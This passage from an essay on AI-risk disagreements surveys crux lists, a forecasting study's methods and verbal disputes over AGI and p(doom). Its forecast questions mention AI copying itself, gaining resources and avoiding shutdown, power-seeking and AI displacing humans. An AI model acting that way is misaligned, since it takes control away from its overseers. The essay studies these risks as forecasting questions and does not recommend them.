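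Mowshowitz calls the list "highly incomplete" and thinks its length reflects the debate, in which "there is no compact central disagreement". When a commenter asked, "If everything is a crux, is anything a crux?", Mowshowitz replied that in general nothing is, and that he had written the list partly to show that no single answer would settle a large share of the arguments. He also conceded that many of the items are unlikely to be crucial. The list doesn't mark which ones, so readers still have to work out what separates any two plans.

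*The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* (Alex Chalmers, Cosmos Institute, 2026) lists five disagreements meant to explain why informed people reach opposing conclusions about the same systems. Chalmers argues that the evidence about AI's future doesn't settle the conclusion, and that people fill the gap with philosophy, political intuition or tribal identity.

| Question | One side | The other side |
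|---|---|---|
| Can language models be conscious? | Yes in principle, if they perform the right functions | No, because consciousness depends on being alive |
| Should we govern AI pre-emptively? | Yes, because some harms are irreversible | No, institutions should respond to specific harms as they appear |
| How are capability and alignment related? | They are independent, so a very capable AI could have any goal | They overlap, because models absorb human values from human text |
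| Can language models generate new explanations? | Yes, because discovery is a kind of information processing | No, they can only recombine what people already know |
| Will AI replace workers? | Yes, because jobs are bundles of tasks that AI can take over | No, because AI will make human work more valuable |

The third question is close to the difficulty of alignment, which appears in most of the scenario tables. The second question does less to explain the plans, because supporting a halt already includes wanting governments to act in advance. MIRI's main argument for a halt doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. Chalmers also leaves out how long a deal between the United States and China would last, which matters for the choice between Plan A and Plan S.

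*What Are the Real Questions in AI?* proposes another, quite different list of five. All are questions of fact, proposed in the hope that people who share expertise on them will stop talking past one another. The first is about timelines, which also appear on Mowshowitz's list. Cottier and Shah left timelines out, and Chalmers treats them as a consequence of the fourth disagreement.

So far the maps haven't converged on a short list of cruxes. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a few beliefs separate the camps, because the maps were not all meant to explain the same thing. MTAIR does resemble Cottier and Shah's diagram, but it isn't independent confirmation because the MTAIR team started from that diagram.

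Judging in advance which questions matter is also hard. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could propose questions whose answers would move a prediction market. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random dates.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could predict what a set of forecasts would disagree about, which is closer to what a mapmaker does. For each of 59 college basketball games, a model wrote nine forecasts from a shared set of scouting reports. The researchers compared every pair of forecasts to find factual questions on which the two took different sides. Separately, they gave the model all the reports and asked it to predict the disagreements. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, it predicted a disagreement about free throws, but the forecasts differed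 over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

The predicted and actual cruxes overlapped less than they would have if they had been pooled and split at random into two lists. This is a demanding comparison because two random halves of one pool tend to have a lot in common. The result therefore shows that the lists were about different things, not that the model did worse than guessing. It also concerns language models rather than people. Still, it is a reason to look for cruxes by comparing finished arguments, as Cottier and Shah and the MTAIR team did in part, instead of asking each side what the disagreement is about.

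### Premises that everyone shares

Cottier and Shah also left out premises they considered important but apparently uncontroversial among people who work on AI safety. One was orthogonality, the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Another was the complexity of value, the idea that no simple formula captures what people care about.

A common definition of a crux makes such omissions almost inevitable. In *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, Aryeh Englander (2024) counts a question as a crux only if its answer would noticeably change a person's estimate of the risk and the person gives both possible answers a non-trivial probability. Englander, one of MTAIR's leaders, was asking individuals about their own uncertainty, so the second condition makes sense there. But it excludes any premise that the person considers settled, however much depends on it.

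Suppose the risk of takeover is 30% if some premise is true and 2% if it is false. An insider who is 99% sure of the premise puts the risk at 29.7% and has no reason to list the premise as a crux. An outsider who gives it a 20% chance puts the risk at 7.6%. Their disagreement about the premise accounts for the whole 22-point gap, yet the premise is missing from the insider's map.

Orthogonality has since become controversial enough to map. It is one side of Chalmers's third disagreement, and Harry Law, a colleague at the Cosmos Institute, provides the other. Law accepts that intelligence doesn't have to imply particular goals in theory, but thinks this is a misleading way to understand models trained on human writing. Asking only whether the thesis is true would therefore miss his disagreement with MIRI, since both accept it.

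Some authors try to correct for this. *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020), written for people who give great weight to the far future, includes questions that some of them seem not to have noticed. Mowshowitz's rule also helps, because it admits questions he considers settled as long as other people disagree with him. Even so, a commenter on *The Crux List* thought it skipped the question of what intelligence is, and that all the other questions depend on this one. Narayanan and Kapoor have doubts about the idea of superintelligence, so they would probably want to start with that question too.

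## What happened when opposing camps looked for their cruxes together?

Most of the maps so far came from one author or a small team. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, had people from both sides search for cruxes together. A study that people on opposing sides design or carry out together is called an adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

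The study grew out of a 2022 tournament in which the institute had specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with an excellent record of short-range prediction) discuss threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for concern, and others that the experts talked mostly to people who agreed with them.

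### Eight weeks of argument

For the follow-up, the researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The researchers also recruited a concerned camp of 11 people they expected to put that chance above 10%, made up of AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, suggested the first candidates for this camp.

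The camps argued about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics began by reading the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other camp, in which the two summarised each other's views and then proposed cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer were "yes".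 The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which was news rather than an argument from the sceptics.

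Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the camps might not have engaged with or understood each other, they might have different expectations for the years up to 2030, they might have different expectations for the long run, or they might disagree about much more than AI. The researchers think the study counts against the first, because participants spent many hours on it and could summarise the other side's arguments well. They also saw differences in worldview, such as how far people trust long theoretical arguments, but did not analyse these in detail.

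Such small shifts in belief may not be unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers classed as "complicated". Those scholars usually had new experiments to argue over, whereas the participants in the AI study mostly had each other's reasoning, and the events that would test it were years away.

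### Measuring how much a question matters

The researchers ranked the candidate cruxes using two measures. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to move their own estimate. Value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates.

Both measures start from a way of scoring the distance between two probabilities:

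$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the average penalty, under a standard scoring rule for forecasts, that someone pays for saying *q* when the right probability is *p*. It is zero if the two are equal. Let *U* be an existential catastrophe by 2100 and *C* a "yes" to the candidate crux. The value of information is then the distance from the present estimate to each possible later estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is:

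$$\mathrm{VOI}=P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)+P(\lnot C)\,D\big(P(U|\lnot C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her risk estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The formula gives 0.0045. That number means little alone, so the researchers divide it by the score of a perfect question, one that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, and get 2.08% for Alice.

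They used logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the second move's raw score is almost nine times the first's. The first move scores higher only when scores are measured as a share of the maximum, at about 5% against 0.8%.

For the value of discrimination, the disagreement between two people with estimates *a* and *b* is the distance measured in both directions, *J(a, b) = D(a‖b) + D(b‖a)*. One part is what the first person would gain by switching to the second person's estimate if the second person were right, and the other part is the reverse. The measure subtracts the disagreement expected after the answer from the disagreement now:

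$$\mathrm{VOD}=J(a,b)-\big[\bar p\,J(a_{\text{yes}},b_{\text{yes}})+(1-\bar p)\,J(a_{\text{no}},b_{\text{no}})\big]$$

A positive result means that the two should end up closer together, and a negative one that they should end up further apart. Dividing by *J(a, b)* gives the share of the disagreement that the question should remove. The remaining term, *p̄*, is the chance of a "yes". The two people usually disagree about that as well, so the researchers pool their views by taking the geometric mean of their odds:

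$$\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}}$$

### Whose probability?

The choice of *p̄* matters a great deal, as an invented example with two forecasters shows. A concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20%, gives a question a 30% chance of a "yes", and would move to 34% on "yes" and 14% on "no". A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12%, gives the same question a 5% chance of a "yes", and would move to 0.5% on "yes" and 0.1% on "no".

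Neither of them expects to move on average:

$$0.30\times34\%+0.70\times14\%=20\%$$

$$0.05\times0.5\%+0.95\times0.1\%=0.12\%$$

This must hold for anyone whose forecasts are consistent, because someone who expected the answer to raise their estimate on balance should raise it now. The researchers asked only for the estimate after a "yes" and calculated the estimate after a "no" from the other numbers, so their data follow this rule automatically.

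The gap between the two forecasters is 19.88 points now. It would be 33.5 points after a "yes" and 13.9 after a "no".

| Probability used | Chance of "yes" | Expected gap (points) | Expected narrowing (points) | Share of disagreement removed (log measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concerned forecaster's | 30% | 19.78 | 0.10 | 9% |
| The sceptic's | 5% | 14.88 | 5.00 | 29% |
| Pooled | 13.1% | 16.46 | 3.42 | 23% |

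The sceptic expects the question to close a quarter of the gap, because the sceptic is almost certain that the answer will be "no", which would lower the concerned forecaster's estimate. The concerned forecaster expects the gap in points to stay almost the same. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average and the other's to move closer. An outside observer who says that a question "should" narrow the gap by 3.4 points is assuming a probability for the answer that lies between theirs.

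Questions can also rank differently on the two measures. This question has 4.9% of the maximum value of information for the concerned forecaster and 2.0% for the sceptic. If both had given it the same chance of a "yes", it could have been just as informative to each of them without bringing them closer together.

### The questions that mattered

The strongest crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". This question, in one of two versions, reduced disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. No other question did so for more than seven pairs.

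Resolving the question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement for the median pair. That pair was Blake, a sceptic at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9% (both names are aliases). Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance and would hardly move whatever the answer. Yael gave it a 31.5% chance and would move up to 30.5% on a "yes" or down to 19.4% on a "no". Rosenberg and colleagues convert the 5.35% into 1.2 of the 22.7 points between Blake and Yael, but that applies a percentage from the log measure to a gap in points. Directly weighting the gaps that would remain after a "yes" and a "no" gives a narrowing of about 1.0 points. Using only Blake's probability of a "yes" gives 1.8 points, and using only Yael's gives almost none.

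The narrowing comes mostly from a "no". If evaluators had found no such abilities by 2030, the concerned camp would be a little less worried. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic thought a "yes" was only 1% likely. The concerned camp was divided about what a "yes" would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving early, while others would be reassured that evaluations could catch it.

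The table gives the median forecasts for this question and six others. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of "yes" (concerned / sceptical) | Concerned estimate of risk (if "yes" / if "no") | Sceptical estimate of risk (if "yes" / if "no") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
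| Do three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Do two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year? | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Does the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Do top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100? | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
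| Does an enforced international agreement pause AI development for six months? | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| Does US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The camps were uncertain about different things. Most of the concerned camp's best questions were about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power. Each camp's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Finding out whether alignment researchers become less worried should widen the median pair's gap from 30 points to about 33. The likely answer is "no", which would make the concerned person more worried and leave the sceptic where they were. The sceptics' median estimate wouldn't move if the answer were "yes" either.

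Six questions, several of them on popular topics, had no value as cruxes for the median person in either camp. They included whether the US government would require tests before companies deploy AI, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and whether growth would speed up. Some of the six may have been badly worded. Two were about whether AI systems with different final aims tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation, and both camps considered that idea important when it came up in other forms.

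The concerned camp did take an interest in a larger economic change, growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Across both camps, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people can control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI is on the way. Even if the camps had agreed on the chance of rapid growth, they would still have disagreed about what it meant for the risk.

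### Why a large gap may have no large crux

The Forecasting Research Institute offers a simple reason for the weak results. If one question could remove most of a large disagreement, the people involved would probably have found it already, compared their evidence on it, and come to disagree less.

The arithmetic also limits how much the answer to a question can be expected to narrow the disagreement. A sceptic at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to an answer that would raise their estimate to 20%, since otherwise their present estimate would have to be higher. A concerned forecaster at 20% could consistently give about an 80% chance to an answer that would lower theirs to 0.12%. Any large narrowing that both people consider likely therefore has to come from reassuring evidence, and there can only be so much of that by 2030, because a few quiet years are weak evidence about the seventy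 that follow.

A gap between forecasts can also come from many moderate differences. Suppose a catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, and the concerned forecaster gives each a 72.5% chance while the sceptic gives each 26%. Their overall forecasts are then 20% and 0.12%, almost exactly the medians at the end of the study. If both learn that one of the five has gone wrong, the concerned forecaster rises to 28% and the sceptic only to 0.46%. Proof that one of the five will never go wrong would end the dispute, but almost nothing that happens by 2030 could provide it.

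One of the sceptics' main arguments was that many separate things would have to go wrong in a short time. Some concerned participants argued the reverse, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. On either view, there is no reason to expect a single belief to explain most of the gap between the two groups.

### The next thousand years

The camps were much closer on some long-run questions. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned camp and 90% among the sceptics. But they disagreed about when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. Sceptics argued that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people,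 that robotics would lag behind, and that people might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

The researchers also asked about a broader group of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The median concerned participant gave these a 40% chance of happening within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave them 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this the headline of its summary, saying that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time.

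| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each median may come from a different person. Two changes to the question produced this agreement. Adding milder disasters, while keeping the period to 2100, raised the sceptics' median from 0.12% to 7.6% and the concerned camp's from 20% to 35%. The sceptics' estimate went from less than a hundredth of the concerned camp's to more than a fifth, although the gap in percentage points grew. Extending the period then closed most of the remaining gap. The sceptics' 30% therefore covers milder disasters as well as extinction, over a longer period. They still thought extinction by 2100 extremely unlikely, with a median of 0.02% for AI causing it intentionally,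 against 12% in the concerned camp.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about timing, which matters to transition plans. Someone who expects AI to take over in 2450 has centuries to find out whether alignment is hard, and so has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt now.

### How far the findings reach

The study included only 22 people, whom the researchers chose for holding opposite views and being good to work with, so it provides little evidence about people in the middle. It also included no one who was nearly certain of disaster, since the highest opening estimate was 65%. Many of the rankings could be due to chance, although the concerned camp's top few were fairly robust. Views also varied within each camp. The sceptics' opening estimates ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, and a question that narrows the gap between one pair can widen the gap between another.

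Nearly all the questions had to resolve by 2030, which makes them checkable but rules out most of the events the camps disagree about. The wording is also a weak point. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong found the criteria for the strongest crux confusing, and thought one version of the shutdown test was far harder than the other requirements and would take a team of human engineers.

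The researchers also never asked how the cruxes are related. If ten questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, together they would remove about 40%. If all ten were signs of the same thing, such as how capable AI is in 2030, the tenth would remove almost nothing more than the first already had. Building a model like MTAIR's, with arrows between the questions, would require this information. No single near-term question in the study explains much of the gap, but how much a combination of them could explain is still unknown.

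People also may not be able to predict their own reactions. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would have gone up to 37% on a "yes". In the hour-long forecasts the figure was 17%, which is lower than the camp's starting point. Concerned participants also expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers were paying attention to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues point out this inconsistency, which is a problem for every map that relies on people's own reports of their cruxes.

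### Moving an estimate without changing a plan

The study asked about risk and not about what anyone should do. A question can be very informative about the first and useless for the second. In decision theory, the value of an answer is how much better a person expects to do by choosing after hearing it than by choosing now:

$$\sum_{c}P(c)\,\max_{a}EU(a\mid c)\;-\;\max_{a}EU(a)$$

Here *c* is the answer, *a* is an action, and *EU* is expected value. If the same action is best for every answer, the two terms are equal and learning the answer is worth nothing.

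Suppose a halt would remove all the risk but have drawbacks as bad as a 10% risk of catastrophe. The concerned forecaster from the invented pair puts the risk at 20% and wants to halt. A "yes" would raise that estimate to 34% and a "no" would lower it to 14%, so a halt would be better either way. The sceptic's estimate would be 0.5% or 0.1%, so the sceptic would want to proceed either way. The question narrows the expected gap between them but gives neither a reason to change plans. If the drawbacks were as bad as a 16% risk, the concerned forecaster would proceed after a "no", and waiting for the answer would be worth 1.4 percentage points of risk. It would still be worth nothing to the sceptic.

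People with very different estimates can also agree about what to do. Several sceptics found their own estimates alarmingly high. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high. A map of plans might not place that person in the sceptical camp.

The conditional forecasts also can't replace estimates of what a policy would do. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9% if an international pause happened and at 21.8% if it didn't. Most participants seem to have considered everything that a pause would reveal about the world, and a world in which governments enforce a pause together is probably one in which they are handling AI well in other ways too. The gap between the two forecasts therefore probably reflects more than the effect of the pause itself, which is what a person needs to know to choose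 a plan.

### Conditional trees

The institute also tried to find better questions by interviewing people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, part of a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. A conditional tree is a simplified network of questions in which each branch assumes an answer to the question before it. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named an event that was at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The interviewee could then assume the event had happened and name the next one.

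The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their views. The forecasters also rated popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms for comparison. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (*p* = 0.025). Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones.

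The best question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and people failing to respond effectively, had 6.3% of the maximum value of information, but it doesn't resolve until 2050. The best question for 2030, about whether AI systems will take basic powers away from many people in some country, for example by freezing their assets or keeping them from voting, had 3.6%. The best platform question had only 0.28%, so "nine times as informative" is a comparison with a very low baseline, set by platforms that weren't trying to find informative questions.

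These interviews support one of the adversarial collaboration's findings, though with samples just as small. Superforecasters again learned most from questions about concrete harms, and experts cared more about alignment and advanced capabilities. But the trees did not test whether better questions bring the camps together. The main comparison used value of information for superforecasters, who were mostly sceptical, and a question can be informative to one camp while widening the gap between the two. Interviewing two dozen people and writing 75 questions was also a lot of work. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to public forecasting, which is an easier way to collect estimates.

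### How the forecasts have fared

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions settle in 2030, but some from an earlier tournament already have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reviews the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

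Over all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants with better short-run records held no particular view of the long-run risks. So far, then, short-run accuracy gives little indication of whose long-run view to trust, and it doesn't show that the experts are also right about catastrophe. This also weakens an argument from the other side. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration wrote that if smart people with a good predictive record aren't persuaded by an argument, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough.

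In the adversarial collaboration, the more worried camp didn't always expect faster progress. One question asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's open problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%. The question was also a poor crux. In the 2023 forecasts, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would be 20% after a "yes" and 23.75% after a "no", while the median sceptic's would be 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no". McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to the forecasters as questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether their estimates change as they predicted.

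## How many cruxes are disputes about words?

The Forecasting Research Institute had to word each question precisely before anyone could forecast it. People writing essays and plans are under less pressure to be precise, so two of them may seem to disagree about AGI or a pause when they only mean different things by the word. If a crux map lists such a verbal dispute as a crux, both sides will look for evidence that can't resolve it.

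### Chalmers's test

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Does he go round the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he is never behind it. People who give different answers can agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

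Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a term in the sentence means. A dispute can also be partly verbal. His test, the "method of elimination", doesn't require anyone to define the term first.

1. Stop using the disputed term and its synonyms.
2. Look for a new sentence that the two people still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. It is part of the dispute if agreeing that it is true would lead them, if they are reasonable, to accept the original sentence, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to reject it.
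3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute isn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If it contains another doubtful term, they repeat the process with that term.
4. If they find none, the dispute is probably verbal, unless they have run out of words for what they disagree about.

When two people disagree about a question of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing X with X₁ and X₂, one for each person's definition, and asking whether they disagree about either.

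The condition in step 2 is almost the same as CFAR's condition for a double crux. Chalmers adds that the new sentence must not resolve the dispute merely by settling what the word means. For example, two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet might both defer to the president of an astronomical society. They could end their argument by learning the president's opinion, but they would learn nothing new about Pluto.

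The exception in step 4 covers what Chalmers calls bedrock disputes, which involve concepts so basic that no simpler words are available. His examples include "ought" and "conscious". Two people could agree on every other fact about a mouse and still disagree, not just verbally, about whether it is conscious. He thinks such cases are rare, but a dispute over whether an AI successor to humanity would have moral value may be one.

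### AGI

OpenAI aims to build AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model probably marked the onset of AGI (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The next month, Demis Hassabis, founder of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI in two to three years. According to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes testing for this by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

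Without the word "AGI", OpenAI is saying that AI can probably now do most paid work better than people, and Hassabis is saying that AI with every human cognitive ability is two or three years away. Both could be true, so the different dates don't show that they disagree. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* describes how Legg uses both ideas. His "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while his "full AGI" can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expected the full version three to six years after the minimal one. Two people who shared all his beliefs could therefore give dates for "AGI" that were years apart.

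Some disputes about AGI seem to be almost entirely about words. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power. Both men can agree about what those models did and how much text the models needed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point about the 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, where people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

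A shared word can also hide a disagreement. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns that the term gives a false impression of consensus about goals. Two people who expect "AGI by 2029" may have very different machines in mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor had to deal with this problem when they compared forecasts with the AI Futures Project, whose earlier scenario was *AI 2027*. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides define "strong AGI" as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, operate autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Such systems can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

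The definition showed that the two sides agreed on more than their readers might have guessed, including that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. It also made it easier to see the remaining disagreement, which isn't about words. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can develop such a system in a laboratory, because it would have to learn through a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace of development. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate dramatically once AI fully automated AI research.

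### Slow takeoff and normal technology

Greenblatt's Plan A includes a slow takeoff, and in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow change, but they mean different things by "slow", and their claims are compatible. Greenblatt is describing how governments could hold back AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society gradually even if nobody holds its capabilities back.

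*AI 2027* predicts progress that is "continuous, but rapid". This counts as a slow takeoff if the term means one without a sudden jump, but not if it means one that lasts many years.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens if nobody holds AI back. Lifland's median estimate is that racing companies would take about a year to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over. Narayanan and Kapoor think bottlenecks outside the AI system would prevent anything like this.

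The phrase "normal technology" leads to the same question. *AI 2027* agrees that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, meaning that it works mostly as a tool and spreads through the economy fairly gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are recommending that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They don't mean that its effects will be mundane or predictable, as some readers assumed. Without the phrase, both sides accept that AI's effects are gradual for now, but they disagree about whether the outside bottlenecks will still hold once AI can do AI research. A map that listed strong AGI, takeoff speed and normality as three separate cruxes would count much of this disagreement three times.

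A related dispute about how fast people are adopting AI is partly verbal. People who call adoption unusually fast point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. These figures don't conflict, because the first measures how many people tried a product and the second measures regular use of one capability. The open question is whether instant access makes people and organisations change their habits faster. Narayanan and Kapoor think it probably does, but only slightly.

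### Pause

Amodei rejects a pause, while Lifland would begin with one. In the forecasting study, "pause" meant an enforced six-month international agreement. Anyone who avoids the word has to say who stops, what they stop doing, for how long, and what would let them start again.

Some people would use the word for the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself proposes. But suppose the proposal is that American companies stop training more capable models while their government negotiates with China. Lifland would probably support this and Amodei would probably oppose it. They would still disagree about whether China would agree to a deal and how much the extra time would improve safety, so this crux is not just a dispute about words.

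### Probability of doom

"Probability of doom", or "p(doom)", is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but people have different catastrophes in mind. Amodei's estimate was for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, while the forecasting study asked about extinction or a near-permanent collapse. One reader of the study's results thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and could therefore honestly give two very different numbers. The study's sceptics gave a much higher median estimate when the question covered milder disasters. Different definitions must therefore explain some of the gap between published estimates, but the study's two camps disagreed widely even under a single definition.

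The study's question about AI takeover was less clear. The question was when AI would have displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The same reader asked whether this included people deferring to AI advisers that really represent their interests. It might also include humans who gradually enhance themselves until they become AIs, or who carefully choose aligned AI successors to control their resources.

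The two camps' median answers were about four centuries apart. If the concerned participants were counting trusted advisers and the sceptics weren't, part of that gap is verbal. The rest is probably substantive, because the sceptics' reasons, such as slow progress in robotics, can be stated without mentioning takeover.

Even people who agree on the definition and give the same probability can mean different things by it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have one. But the evidence shows a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one.

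Lohn describes such a state of evidence with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). He calls *C* the Belief in the event and *C* + *I* its Plausibility, and calculates the probability as

$$P=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

The last column of the table uses a different rule, which splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes.

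| Case | *C* | *N* | *I* | Plausibility | Probability (Lohn's formula) | Probability (ignorance split evenly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Catastrophe, no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
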